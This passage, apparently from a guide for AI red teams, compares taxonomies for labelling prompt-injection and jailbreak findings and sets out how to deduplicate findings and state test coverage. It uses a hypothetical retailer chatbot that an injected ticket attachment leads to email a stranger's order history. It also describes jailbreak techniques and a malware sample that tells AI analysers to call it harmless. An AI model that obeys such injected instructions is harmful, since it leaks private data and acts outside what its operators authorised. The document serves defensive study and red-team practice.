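- NIST AI 600-1 (a profile for generative AI) and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework
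- OWASP's agentic list, its GenAI Data Security list, and AIVSS, its system for scoring severity
- the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body

NIST AI 100-2 is not among them, so a team that wants one of its index numbers has to look it up separately. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on 1 September 2026, is a larger resource that matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks.

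The appendix is "version-pinned", meaning that it states which version of each framework it matched, so a change to one of the nine can't silently alter what the table means. But the table doesn't cover later versions. On 13 October 2026, ten weeks after OWASP published, MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) mentions new AI-focused techniques, which include prompt injection according to a Japanese news report, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). OWASP's appendix predates that technique, so what it shows about ATT&CK equivalents of LLM01:2026 was correct in August but is now out of date.

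Omitting the edition causes the most confusion with OWASP's labels, because their numbers are ranks and can change between editions. Black Lantern reported its client's chatbot as excessive agency, which is LLM06 in the 2025 edition. A reader who looked up only "LLM06" in the current list would find Unbounded Consumption and might start checking the client's spending limits. ATLAS and CWE don't renumber their entries like this, but they do rename and divide them. ATLAS's AI Agent Tool Invocation used to be LLM Plugin Compromise, and a report from before September 2025 could not have used the triggered form of AML.T0051. If a report doesn't give the version, readers can't tell whether the red team rejected that label or didn't have it.

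Even a current crosswalk matches categories only roughly. Ogbanufe and Agrawal compared 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's Top 10 and found "substantial but uneven alignment". Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in ATLAS, and OWASP's list did not cover attackers' preparation. Such gaps are to be expected because OWASP lists risks, while ATLAS records attackers' behaviour. A team should use a crosswalk to find candidate labels, then check each one against its own evidence.

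### The objection about harmful content

Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework, published in December 2025, classifies harmful content in the same scheme as injection, poisoning and the misuse of tools. Cisco argues that the established frameworks each cover only part of the field and treat security separately from content safety, the prevention of harmful output. The taxonomy has attackers' objectives at the top, followed by techniques and more specific subtechniques.

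The existing frameworks label an injection by how someone got the content out, not by what the content was. The swearing by DPD's chatbot would be labeled LLM01:2026 and AML.T0051.000, and the same two labels would apply if the message had produced instructions for making a weapon. The frameworks do address content outside the labels themselves. ATLAS's definition of direct injection mentions harmful content, NIST counts misuse among the attacker's goals, and CWE-1427 gives racial slurs as a possible consequence.

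Cisco's objection therefore matters most for findings where the attack produces forbidden content. A red team that uses only the security labels has to describe that content in words or add a category from the operator's content policy. The division doesn't affect the retailer's case, because the email contained nothing offensive.

### Labelling the retailer's finding

Each scheme has a label for some part of the attack on the retailer's chatbot.

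| Scheme and version | Label | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, v1.0 | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection, with LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure and LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | The risks to the application |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | The same risk, where the model acts through tools |
| MITRE ATLAS, data version on the day of labelling | AML.T0051.001, indirect prompt injection | The attacker's technique |
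| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection; privacy goal; resource control | What the attacker wanted and could change |
| CWE 4.19.1 | CWE-1427, with CWE-862 Missing Authorization | The flaws in the product |

These labels don't contradict each other, and they are useful to different people. Someone collecting attacks on support chatbots would search by the ATLAS number, and a manager comparing risks across several applications would probably want OWASP's. The engineer who has to fix the chatbot may find CWE-862 the most useful entry in the table. It means that the software never checked whether the person behind the request had a right to the record, and the access rule that would have stopped the leak adds that check.

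Some of these labels apply only when a finding involves injection. Black Lantern's finding did not, so AML.T0051 and CWE-1427 would be wrong for it, but LLM03:2026 and probably CWE-862 would still apply.

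## How are attacks sorted by technique?

The labels LLM01:2026 and AML.T0051 both mean "prompt injection". Lu (2026), in *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy*, complains that people use this term for how an attack arrived, how it worked, what the attacker wanted and what happened as a result. The DPD customer who got a chatbot to swear used a prompt injection, and so did the outsider who obtained a stranger's order history from the retailer. An engineer who knows only that an attack was a prompt injection doesn't know whether to look at the chat window or the ticket system, or whether any data has leaked.

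McHugh points out that exploit developers describe a buffer overflow, a classic attack on a program's memory, by its parts, but describe a prompt injection by quoting it. As a result, he argues, two analysts can't agree whether a typed message that gives a chatbot an unrestricted persona is the same kind of attack as instructions hidden in white text on the white page of a CV.

Several published schemes sort attacks by technique. A scheme helps a red team only if people apply it consistently, so a fair test is whether two analysts would give the same prompt the same label.

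### One category per prompt

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that builds benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. In February 2026 it released version 0.7 of its jailbreak work. MLCommons (2026) stresses that this version was a taxonomy for building a benchmark, rather than a benchmark itself.

The taxonomy sorts typed messages by mechanism, meaning how a message gets past the model's safety controls. The content that the attacker wants makes no difference. A request for weapon instructions and a request for someone's private data belong together if the attacker disguised them in the same way. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, divide attacks into four families:

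- **Perturbation:** the attacker changes the wording or spelling of a request but keeps its meaning.
- **Encoding abuse:** the attacker converts the request into another representation, or wraps it in a rigid format.
- **Overt carriers:** the attacker openly tells the model to set its rules aside, or gives it a role that has the same effect.
- **Composition and ordering:** the attacker relies on the arrangement of the parts within the message.

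These families divide into eight categories and then into seventeen leaves, the most specific labels. Each division follows a single written criterion. The analyst assigns every prompt to exactly one leaf, based on the dominant technique if the prompt mixes several.

To build the tree, Maple and colleagues collected attacks from research and practitioner sources dating from 2015 to 2025. They placed each attack in a draft tree and flagged any that fitted two leaves or none. They first tightened the definitions, and split or merged leaves only when that failed. They then placed the whole collection again, repeating this until every attack had one place. The tree therefore fits the attacks used to build it, but that is weaker evidence that someone outside the team will place a new attack correctly.

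The one-leaf rule, which assigns each prompt to a single category, makes counts repeatable. Category totals add up to the number of prompts, and nobody can inflate coverage by counting one prompt under three headings. Without fixed categories, a model may appear to improve when the testers have only changed the mix of attacks.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) published the first full benchmark to use the taxonomy, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They ran twelve known attacks, with at least one from each of the eight categories, against eight models. They discarded the results of one attack because of a limitation in their automated evaluator, which left the Content Framing and Deception category without a result. The taxonomy let them report this gap, whereas with an informal list few readers would have known what was missing. Outsiders can't check the labels because MLCommons keeps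 the identity of the attacks secret to stop developers from tuning their models to them, but authorised auditors can see the records.

Because of the rule, version 0.7 has no category for prompts that combine several techniques when none clearly dominates. Maple and colleagues leave such prompts to a future version. They also exclude attacks that unfold over several turns and all indirect injection, including instructions in uploaded documents. The retailer's case is therefore out of scope, as are the attacks on Slack AI, GitHub and Copilot.

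### Several techniques at once

People who attack a chatbot by hand often mix techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a red-teaming challenge for 48 students on a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. The nine tasks included drawing out biased statements, obtaining dangerous information and extracting a hidden word from the system prompt. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian and with about three adversarial prompts each. The attack succeeded in 185 of these conversations.

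The researchers labelled the conversations by hand, giving each as many techniques as it contained. Their taxonomy combines earlier classifications with what they saw in the challenge, and has seven families:

- **Impersonation and fictional scenarios:** the attacker gives the model a role or story in which its rules seem not to apply.
- **Privilege escalation:** the attacker claims special authority, or claims that the restrictions are off.
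- **Persuasion:** the attacker argues, flatters, hurries or threatens.
- **Cognitive overload and attention misalignment:** the attacker buries the request in a long or complicated task.
- **Encoding and obfuscation:** the attacker disguises the text of the request.
- **Goal conflict:** the attacker gives the model an aim that competes with its safety rules.
- **Data poisoning:** the attacker fills the conversation with false premises or bad examples, often step by step.

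Two of these names have different meanings elsewhere. Security engineers normally use "privilege escalation" for gaining real permissions, whereas here the attacker only claims to have them. On OWASP's list, "data poisoning" means tampering with the data a model learns from or retrieves. Anyone who uses either name in a report needs to say which scheme it comes from.

Most of the conversations carried several labels. The published totals for the seven families, plus the separate categories for ready-made automatic triggers and plain requests, add up to 2,457 labels for 1,364 conversations. Some students changed technique between turns, so this figure overstates the difficulty for MLCommons, which labels single messages. It still suggests that an analyst who had to pick one dominant technique would often find more than one that could fit.

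The category for plain requests covers 110 conversations in which the student just asked for what the task required. Seven of those requests succeeded. A red team should report such successes, even though they involve no technique to label.

Giarrusso and colleagues then tested whether their taxonomy would help a model recognise jailbreaks. They selected 91 successful jailbreaks, excluding attacks on the system prompt's rules and secrets because they thought malicious intent was too subjective to judge in those cases. GPT-5 read the user's side of each conversation and had to name a jailbreak technique or label the conversation benign. Without the taxonomy, it recognised 60 of the 91 as attacks (65.9%). With the taxonomy in its instructions, it recognised 71 (78.0%), including 13 it had missed before, but it missed two it had previously recognised.

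The test contained no harmless conversations, so a detector that labeled everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't measure whether the taxonomy also made GPT-5 more likely to flag harmless conversations.

GPT-5 did much worse at identifying the technique. In a second test, it read each conversation up to the final reply and had to name the techniques likely to make the model comply. On average, it found 22% of the researchers' family labels without the taxonomy and 26% with it. The 22% may partly reflect how the researchers matched GPT-5's own descriptions to their categories. Even so, the taxonomy helped GPT-5 more with noticing attacks than with naming techniques.

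### Technique apart from objective

Some of the confusion over labels comes from mixing up an attacker's technique with their goal. HiddenLayer, the company behind the Claude Computer Use demonstration, separates the two in its Adversarial Prompt Engineering (APE) taxonomy, first published in 2025.

According to HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy*, an analyst can observe prompts, techniques (repeatable patterns in prompts) and tactics (groups of techniques that exploit the same mechanism), but usually has to infer the attacker's objective from the context and what the system did. Under HiddenLayer's procedure, the analyst therefore tags the observable behaviour first and adds an objective only if the context supports one.

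MITRE uses "tactic" for the attacker's immediate aim. Lu argues that this works well for ordinary network attacks but badly for prompts, because one technique can serve many aims. The same disguised instruction might expose a system prompt in one product and trigger an unauthorised payment in another, and these problems need different fixes.

The first version of APE separated technique from objective, but its flat list of nine objectives mixed intentions, impacts and methods. One was evading a filter, which is normally a step towards something else. The June 2026 revision replaced the list with specific objectives grouped under three kinds of impact familiar from ordinary security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The retailer's case would come under confidentiality because one customer's data was leaked to another person, and under integrity because the email tool was used without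 authorisation.

One objective, violating a content policy, has subcategories for different kinds of content, such as help with phishing or self-harm. These add some of the detail that Cisco found missing from the established security labels.

A red team has less need to infer an attack's objective because it chose the objective itself. HiddenLayer's team uses impacts and objectives to define success before it starts, and uses tactics and techniques to make sure it tries a broad range of attacks. Inferring the objective is harder for a defender who finds a strange prompt in a log and doesn't know who sent it.

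In the June revision, Lu also added three techniques, including attempts to manipulate a second model that judges the first one's output. He removed four techniques and turned three others into subtypes. "Zero-Shot Prompting", one of those removed, was so broad that it overlapped with ordinary use of a chatbot. As with OWASP's numbers, a report that uses an APE label should include the version.

### The parts of one attack

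McHugh's component model, published in August 2026, divides an attack into seven parts. Five describe the text or file that carries the attack. The other two, the delivery vector and the return channel, describe its surroundings.

| Component | What it records | The retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The innocent-looking content around the instruction | The document attached to the ticket |
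| Delivery vector | Direct or indirect arrival, and the channel | Indirect, through the ticket tool |
| Concealment | Anything that hides the instruction from people or filters | None, if the document shows it openly |
| Context-break | Anything that makes the model treat the next text as a new instruction | Depends on the document's wording |
| Privilege escalation | Overcoming a refusal, misusing permissions the chatbot already has, or both | Misuse of existing permissions |
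| Payload | The attacker's objectives, in order | Open another customer's ticket, then email the order history |
| Return channel | How the results reach the attacker | Email |

A separate field records whether the attack persists after the session ends. It would be empty for the retailer but would contain "memory" for Rehberger's attack on Copilot.

Components can be empty. McHugh's example is a malware prototype, found by Check Point Research in 2025, that contained an instruction for any AI system analysing it to declare it harmless. The return channel is null because the attacker needed nothing sent back. The instruction failed against the models Check Point tested, but McHugh thinks the record is still worth keeping because a better version of the attack would have the same structure.

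One fragment of text can also fill more than one component, so the mixed attacks that MLCommons sets aside fit easily into this scheme. The labels depend on what the attacker wants the system to do, not on the wording. If the outsider completely rewrote the attachment but still asked for another customer's order history, the payload entry would stay the same.

McHugh intends the model for classifying attacks, not as a guide to building guardrails. An engineer could still use the retailer's column to list places to intervene, which the label "prompt injection" alone doesn't identify.

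### Categories drawn from the literature

Iyer and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every attack on a deployed model from their 932 papers, then merged the 6,366 mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks. Many duplicates came from inconsistent naming. One well-known method appeared under 29 names across 376 papers. A red team that searches under only one name could easily miss most earlier reports of the same attack.

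Iyer and colleagues designed the hierarchy themselves, and the model then sorted most of the attacks into it. Of the 507 leaves, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. The researchers added the other 106 for attacks they knew from elsewhere or thought possible.

They also placed every leaf on a grid. Its four rows are the attacker's goals: getting past safety training, hijacking systems and tools, extracting information, and disrupting the service. Its six columns are techniques, each defined by the defence it gets around. For example, obfuscation gets around input filters, and indirect injection crosses the boundary between trusted and untrusted sources.

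Iyer and colleagues used the grid to see what public benchmarks test. HarmBench covers four cells, all about getting past safety training. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover indirect injection that hijacks tools or extracts information. Together the three cover at most six of the 24 cells, and three more benchmarks covered no additional ones. None of the six benchmarks tests attacks on a model's internal workings or attacks that disrupt service, although one published disruption attack made a model produce 46 times as many tokens.

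Benchmarks cover 25% of the cells but about 80% of the leaves, because they concentrate on the attacks that researchers study most. Four of the 18 untested cells contain no leaves, so there may be little to test there yet. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count by cells, arguing that the amount of research on a threat doesn't measure its importance. That is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the 25% could wrongly conclude that benchmarks miss three quarters of known attacks.

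### Would two analysts choose the same label?

The schemes ask analysts to make different decisions, and so leave room for different disagreements.

| Scheme | What the analyst labels | Technique labels allowed | A likely disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v0.7 | One typed message | One | Which technique is dominant |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | A conversation | Several | How many techniques to list |
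| HiddenLayer's APE | A prompt or sequence of prompts | Several | Whether the context supports an objective |
| McHugh | A whole attack | Several, across seven components | Where one objective ends and the next begins |
| Iyer and colleagues | An attack from a paper | One leaf, in one cell | Which defence the attack gets around |

The retailer's case is hard to place even in the grid. It clearly belongs in the indirect injection column, but its row is debatable. The chatbot sent an email, which suggests hijacking a tool, but the attacker wanted an order history, which suggests extracting information. The taxonomy has no leaf for indirect injection aimed at information, so an analyst who starts from the leaves would choose hijacking. But the audit lists two benchmarks as testing that combination, so an analyst who starts there could choose extraction.

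Iyer and colleagues measured agreement directly. Two annotators labelled 115 attacks independently and chose the same cell for 86.1% of them, or 99 attacks. For the individual leaves, the researchers report a kappa of 0.70. Kappa corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.70 across hundreds of possible leaves is a good result. But these annotators labelled attacks that researchers had already named and explained in papers. A red team often has only a transcript, so its analysts may well agree less.

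The researchers also had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, relabel 200 attacks. It chose the same target as Gemini for 94.5% of them and the same cell for 80.5%, and most disagreements were over technique. This seems to contradict HiddenLayer's view that technique is observable while the objective is uncertain. Chance probably explains some of the difference between the two agreement rates. Nearly three quarters of the leaves are in one row, so two labellers guessing in those proportions would match on the target about 58% of the time and on the cell about 15%.

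There is less evidence for the other schemes. Maple and colleagues require that independent annotators reach the same label, and the one-leaf rule and written criteria should help. The reliability figures in their benchmark report measure agreement on judgments of model responses, not on attack technique. Nine reviewers judged 40 responses, and reliability was 0.88 on whether a response was unsafe, 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help.

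Giarrusso and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed, and neither Lu nor McHugh describes a trial in which several people labelled the same prompts. But McHugh gives decision rules to reduce disagreement. For instance, text that would pass as ordinary work without the malicious instruction counts as carrier, and text that someone has hidden or transformed counts as concealment. He accepts that analysts will still draw some boundaries differently.

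For single typed messages, MLCommons' rules look the most likely to lead different reviewers to the same label. McHugh's model gives an engineer more information, but two complete records of the same attack can differ in many more places. A red team could reasonably use his components to describe each finding and a much coarser set of categories to count findings.

Any team that publishes such counts can check them by having two people label the same sample independently, as Iyer and colleagues did. Sixteen disagreements in 115 would hardly affect a statement that most findings involved indirect injection, but could easily reverse the order of two techniques with 20 and 23 findings.

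## How do red teams tell new findings from repeats, and tested ground from untested?

A red team has to decide which findings are the same before it can count them. Automated tools can reword one injection thousands of times, and each version that works counts as a successful prompt. At the hypothetical retailer, a thousand rewordings of the outsider's attachment would still expose only one weakness, which one access rule would fix.

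*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) adapts a search algorithm called Go-Explore to red-team testing. In one small example, a three-minute run produced 26 findings, but only five were real attacks, all of the same type. Three one-minute runs produced seven findings in total, including three real attacks of two types.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes measures harder to inflate. Its discovery rate counts unique, validated vulnerabilities per unit of time. Separate scores measure how many of six threat categories a run reached and how far its attacks differ from known ones.

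### A bigger collection, a weaker agent

Repeats also matter when developers retrain a model on the attacks that beat it. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn to write indirect injections by trial and reward. Each tool attacked two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every injection that worked.

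They then retrained each model on each collection in two ways. In fine-tuning, the model learned to copy recorded examples of good behaviour, and in reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. The researchers tested the retrained agents with three unseen attacks on 40 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and took the worst of the three scores. They later repeated the exercise with PIPETTE, their own tool, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new strategy.

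| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B:** attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Tasks hijacked after fine-tuning (of 40) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning (of 40) | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| **Llama-8B:** attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Tasks hijacked after fine-tuning (of 40) | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Tasks hijacked after reinforcement learning (of 40) | 10 | 11 | 4 |

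In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 20 November), Zorz (2026) reported that PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models. However, agents trained on PISmith's attacks were easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons. Only one of the four gaps is large, and the others are one or two tasks. Zorz also notes that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the figures describe known weak spots.

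The study compares retrained agents only with each other, so it doesn't show that retraining made any agent worse. PIPETTE's collection was the largest and produced the strongest agent every time, so size itself wasn't the problem.

He et al. suspect that RL-Hammer and PISmith kept reusing a few strategies. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks are based on wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing the same attack.

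To measure duplication, the researchers first had a language model explain how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers, *x*, and used an algorithm to find a small set of shared strategies, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, that could approximately rebuild every explanation:

*x* ≈ γ₁*d*₁ + γ₂*d*₂ + …

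Most of the weights γ are zero, so each attack uses only a few strategies. For a new attack, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely the known strategies explain it. The software rescales this rating to between 0 and 1 to give the Explainability Score. A score near 1 means the attack repeats known strategies, and a score near 0 means it uses a strategy that isn't in the collection.

The researchers used the score to check whether each collection kept gaining new strategies as it grew. A collection that did should have become better at explaining a separate set of attacks that none of the tools had produced. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, while PISmith's stalled or declined after the early rounds. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same models. These results fit the researchers' explanation, but the researchers have not checked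 the model's ratings against human ones and don't claim that repetition fully accounts for the weaker agents.

### Nine dimensions, including the user's task

The Explainability Score compares only the attackers' texts, but Chang and colleagues argue that nobody can classify an injection from its text alone. Suppose a document asks the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user only wanted a summary of the document, but it has acted correctly if the user asked it to do whatever the document says.

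The system's trust policy can also change the classification. An email asking for details of a planned share sale may be routine if it comes from a colleague but an attack if it comes from a stranger. Chang and colleagues therefore classify the injected instruction together with the user's authorised task and relevant facts about the system, such as which sources it trusts and what is stored in its memory.

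Their taxonomy covers indirect injection only. It has nine dimensions with two categories each, and it includes a dimension only if switching between its categories would affect which defences work. For example, a defence that restricts untrusted sources may stop a one-off instruction but miss a rule stored in the agent's memory, because the rule later looks like trusted guidance.

| Dimension | The two categories | The retailer's case |
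|---|---|---|
| Source label | The system's policy treats the source as untrusted or trusted | Untrusted, if the policy covers customers' attachments |
| Fragmentation | The attack is in one payload or spread over several | One payload |
| Presentation visibility | The user's normal view shows the instruction or hides it | Visible, if the document shows it openly |
| Instruction interpretability | A reader understands it directly or must first decode or translate it | Direct, if it is in plain language |
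| Conditionality | The instruction applies at once or only if something happens | Unconditional |
| Agent state modification | The attack leaves the agent's stored state alone or tries to change it | Leaves it alone |
| Topic relation | The attack is unrelated or related to the subject of the user's task | Unrelated |
| Intended effect | The attack changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | Changes the actions |
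| Original-task completion | The attacker means to disrupt the user's task or preserve it | Preserve |

The source label depends on the retailer's policy. If the retailer trusts everything in the ticket system, the same attachment counts as a trusted source, and a defence aimed at untrusted sources would not apply to it.

Topic relation is harder to judge. Chang and colleagues label the GitHub attack related to the user's task because the injection looked like part of the issue the user wanted resolved. The retailer's employee wanted only a summary of one ticket, and another customer's orders are a different subject even though they are in the same system.

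Three dimensions (agent state modification, intended effect and original-task completion) describe what the attacker designed the injection to do. Chang and colleagues keep a separate record, made after the test, of what the agent did. If the retailer's chatbot emailed the order history but failed to produce the summary, the attack would still be labelled as preserving the task, and the missing summary would go in the record of that run. If the label depended on the outcome, one attack could change category from one run to the next, and a team might count it twice.

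### What the benchmarks leave out

Chang and colleagues also applied their taxonomy to nine benchmarks, chosen for variety. Most of the attacks consist of a single, visible, plainly worded instruction that takes effect immediately and doesn't alter the agent's memory. The less common properties appear mainly in benchmarks built to study them.

The number of attacks in a collection is a poor measure of their variety. LLMail-Inject, a collection from a public competition, contains 208,095 distinct attacks on an email assistant, but the attackers' goals come from only four scenarios.

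The researchers looked at every pair of dimensions to see which properties the benchmarks test together. The nine dimensions form 36 pairs, each with four possible combinations of categories, for a total of 144 combinations. Together, the nine benchmarks miss 19 of these, or 13.2%. Fifteen of the missing combinations are among the 36 that pair two less common categories, such as a hidden instruction that also changes the agent's memory. The benchmarks miss only four of the other 108.

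A combination counts as tested if it appears at least once in any of the nine benchmarks, so a team that runs only one of them is likely to leave far more than 13% of combinations untested.

An experiment with 40 AgentDojo cases shows how such gaps can lead a team to miss attacks that work. None of the original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, with or without added defences. The researchers then generated 40 variants with a different combination of properties. Seven succeeded with no added defence, and between one and eight succeeded with each of four defences. Some variants also changed the user's task or the attacker's goal, so the new combination may not explain the whole difference.

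Labelling thousands of test cases by hand is slow, so Chang and colleagues tried automating it. They compared labels from four OpenAI models with human labels on 1,049 cases, leaving out the source label. The automatic and human labels agreed completely on fragmentation and interpretability, but simple rules assigned those labels, not the models. On topic relation and task completion, the three newer models generally matched the human labels more often than GPT-5.4-mini did, especially for banking tasks.

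Many of the hard cases depended on how broadly the user's task was read. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the injected instruction was to make a different transfer. GPT-5.6-Luna labelled the attack "related" because both were payments, but the human label was "unrelated". Luna labelled the whole set for $0.91, so a red team could reasonably use such a model for a first pass and have people check the labels that depend on the user's task.

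### PIAtlas: how the text is built

PIAtlas, the taxonomy that *SoK* introduced in October 2026, classifies only how an injected text is constructed. It leaves out how the text arrives, what the attacker wants, and how anyone found the attack. The researchers describe a model's response to an instruction as six decisions, each based on a different part of the text, and define a class of attack for each:

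- **Instruction manipulation** changes the instruction itself.
- **Structural spoofing** changes where the text appears to come from.
- **Obfuscation** makes the text harder to inspect.
- **Social engineering** supplies a reason to comply.
- **Scenario framing** changes the situation in which the model judges the request.
- **Output coercion** restricts the form of the response.

The six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, and one attack can have several labels. The researchers would add a seventh class if they found attacks that worked through some other part of the text.

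PIAtlas gives the same text the same labels whatever the user asked for, but the text's labels in the nine dimensions can change with the user's task. PIAtlas also covers direct injection. In the retailer's case, applying PIAtlas would require the attachment's exact wording. A plain request would be labeled only as instruction manipulation, while a false claim of authority would add the social engineering label.

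The researchers labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks. Agent Security Bench has 2,000 of them but covers only two of the six classes, largely because it repeats the same 400 tool names in different wrappers. A set of 20 templates from a 2023 paper covers all six, and AgentDojo covers four. The researchers conclude that benchmarks should report which classes they cover, and that red teams should measure coverage by the number of classes rather than the number of prompts.

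They also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, where people competed against live defences. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of these, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates. Most competition entries failed, so the 69% reflects how often people tried obfuscation rather than how often it worked. The gap still suggests that a good benchmark score is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against attackers who can adapt.

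A language model assigned the PIAtlas labels. On a sample of 300, its labels closely matched one researcher's, scoring 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 means no missing or surplus labels.

Finding repeats by textual similarity worked less well. The researchers had software group the benchmark templates, using a model instructed to focus on how each template was constructed. Two templates with identical techniques landed in the same group 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time if they came from different ones, because each benchmark has its own style of wording. A similarity check may therefore help a red team remove repeats from one tool's output, but it could easily miss the same attack in another team's report.

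### When to merge two findings

Two findings can have matching labels and still be different. The retailer's case has the same nine labels as the GitHub attack except for topic relation, but the two are in different products, and fixing one would not fix the other.

The CVE system for numbering vulnerabilities has a more useful test. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, organisations that assign the numbers should consider whether flaws are "Independently Fixable". If a flaw depends on another condition to occur, the two count as one vulnerability. A related rule, quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules*, assigns a single number to products that are vulnerable because they share code.

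A red team can adapt this for chatbots by merging two findings if the attacks used the same entry point, got past the same guardrail and need the same fix. *GreyZone* (2026) distinguishes an attack's objective, its surface (the interfaces or content the attacker can reach) and its payload. Two attacks that differ only in payload are usually repeats.

| Another attack on the retailer | Merge with the original finding? | Reason |
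|---|---|---|
| The outsider rewords the attachment | Yes | The access rule stops both versions |
| The outsider hides the instruction from the employee | Yes | One of the nine labels changes, but the fix does not |
| The attachment makes the chatbot send a fraudulent message to an address the outsider supplies | No | The access rule limits which records the chatbot can read, not whom it can email |
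| A customer uses the chat window to get someone else's order history | No | The chat needs its own check on who is asking |

Whether a finding counts as new or a repeat can depend on the fix. An access rule would stop the retailer's leak whatever strategy the outsider used. If the retailer retrained the model instead, the work of He and colleagues suggests that training on one strategy might leave others open, so the team should track each strategy separately.

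The CVE Program advises against treating a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection method as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. By that standard, fifty rewordings that get past the retailer's filter are evidence of a known limit. But if the filter never receives attachments, that is a separate finding, because engineers can fix it by sending them through it.

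A team that merges variants into one finding should not discard them. It can keep a varied sample and rerun it after the fix. If one variant still works, it does not share a fix with the others and needs its own finding.

### How to state what nobody tested

A list of findings doesn't show where the team looked. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an online guide, recommends setting minimum coverage before the test begins, including which parts of the system to test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. It also says the final report should name any untested categories, because "coverage gaps are findings".

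The guide also recommends testing through the same route as real input. If the retailer's red team pasted the attachment's text straight into the model, it would learn nothing about the ticket tool or any filter on it. The coverage statement should therefore include the route, model version, permissions and settings the team used.

Chang and colleagues ask people who build benchmarks to disclose what they deliberately left out and why, and to say which properties they could not determine. They also distinguish properties that a system cannot have from properties with missing information. This distinction is just as useful in a red-team report, where a blank entry could mean that a property cannot apply, that information is missing, or that the team ran out of time.

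The retailer's team might write:

| Area | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Visible instructions in attachments | Tested | One finding, with its variants |
| Hidden instructions in attachments | Not tested | The team ran out of time |
| Attacks split across several tickets | Not tested | The test system held only one ticket at a time |
| Images attached to tickets | Excluded | The retailer is replacing this feature |
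| Changes to the chatbot's memory | Ruled out | The chatbot keeps nothing between sessions |
| Attacks through trusted sources | Unknown | The retailer has no written trust policy |

Red teams also need to state the limits of their testing. For the hardest part of their evaluation, He and colleagues report using two attack methods, a small model to write the attacks, and about 250 attempts on each of 40 tasks. They add that an attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often.

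Each status applies only to the system as it was during the test. If the retailer later lets its chatbot remember customers between sessions, the memory entry changes from "ruled out" to "not tested", even if nobody has changed the model.

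## What does a written finding contain?

A written finding should let someone who wasn't at the test repeat the attack, see why it worked and fix the weakness. At the hypothetical retailer, that person may be an engineer who tries the attachment once, gets an ordinary summary and closes the report. A chatbot can respond differently to the same input, so the finding needs details that an ordinary software bug report can leave out.

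### Where the fields come from

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides an exercise into fifteen steps, the last seven of which cover records, reports and fixes. The institute recommends two documents. The red team writes a report of results, which the system's managers check for factual errors. The managers then write a final report that adds the effect on the business and a risk assessment. This division suits the retailer, whose red team can show that an order history reached an outsider but probably doesn't know what such a leak would cost. If a weakness is serious and urgent, the institute advises telling the people responsible immediately, before either document is written.

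OWASP has published a GenAI Red Teaming Manual, which OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists as version 1.0 with an eight-phase method. It is a different document from the GenAI Red Teaming Guide that OWASP (2025) announced in January 2025. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes the phases:

1. **Planning and scoping:** objectives, skills and rules of engagement.
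2. **Reconnaissance and fingerprinting:** what the team can learn about the target's design and defences.
3. **Surface mapping:** every point where someone can reach or influence the system.
4. **Exploitation:** the attacks themselves.
5. **Persistence and escalation:** whether a compromise outlasts the session or leads to restricted actions.
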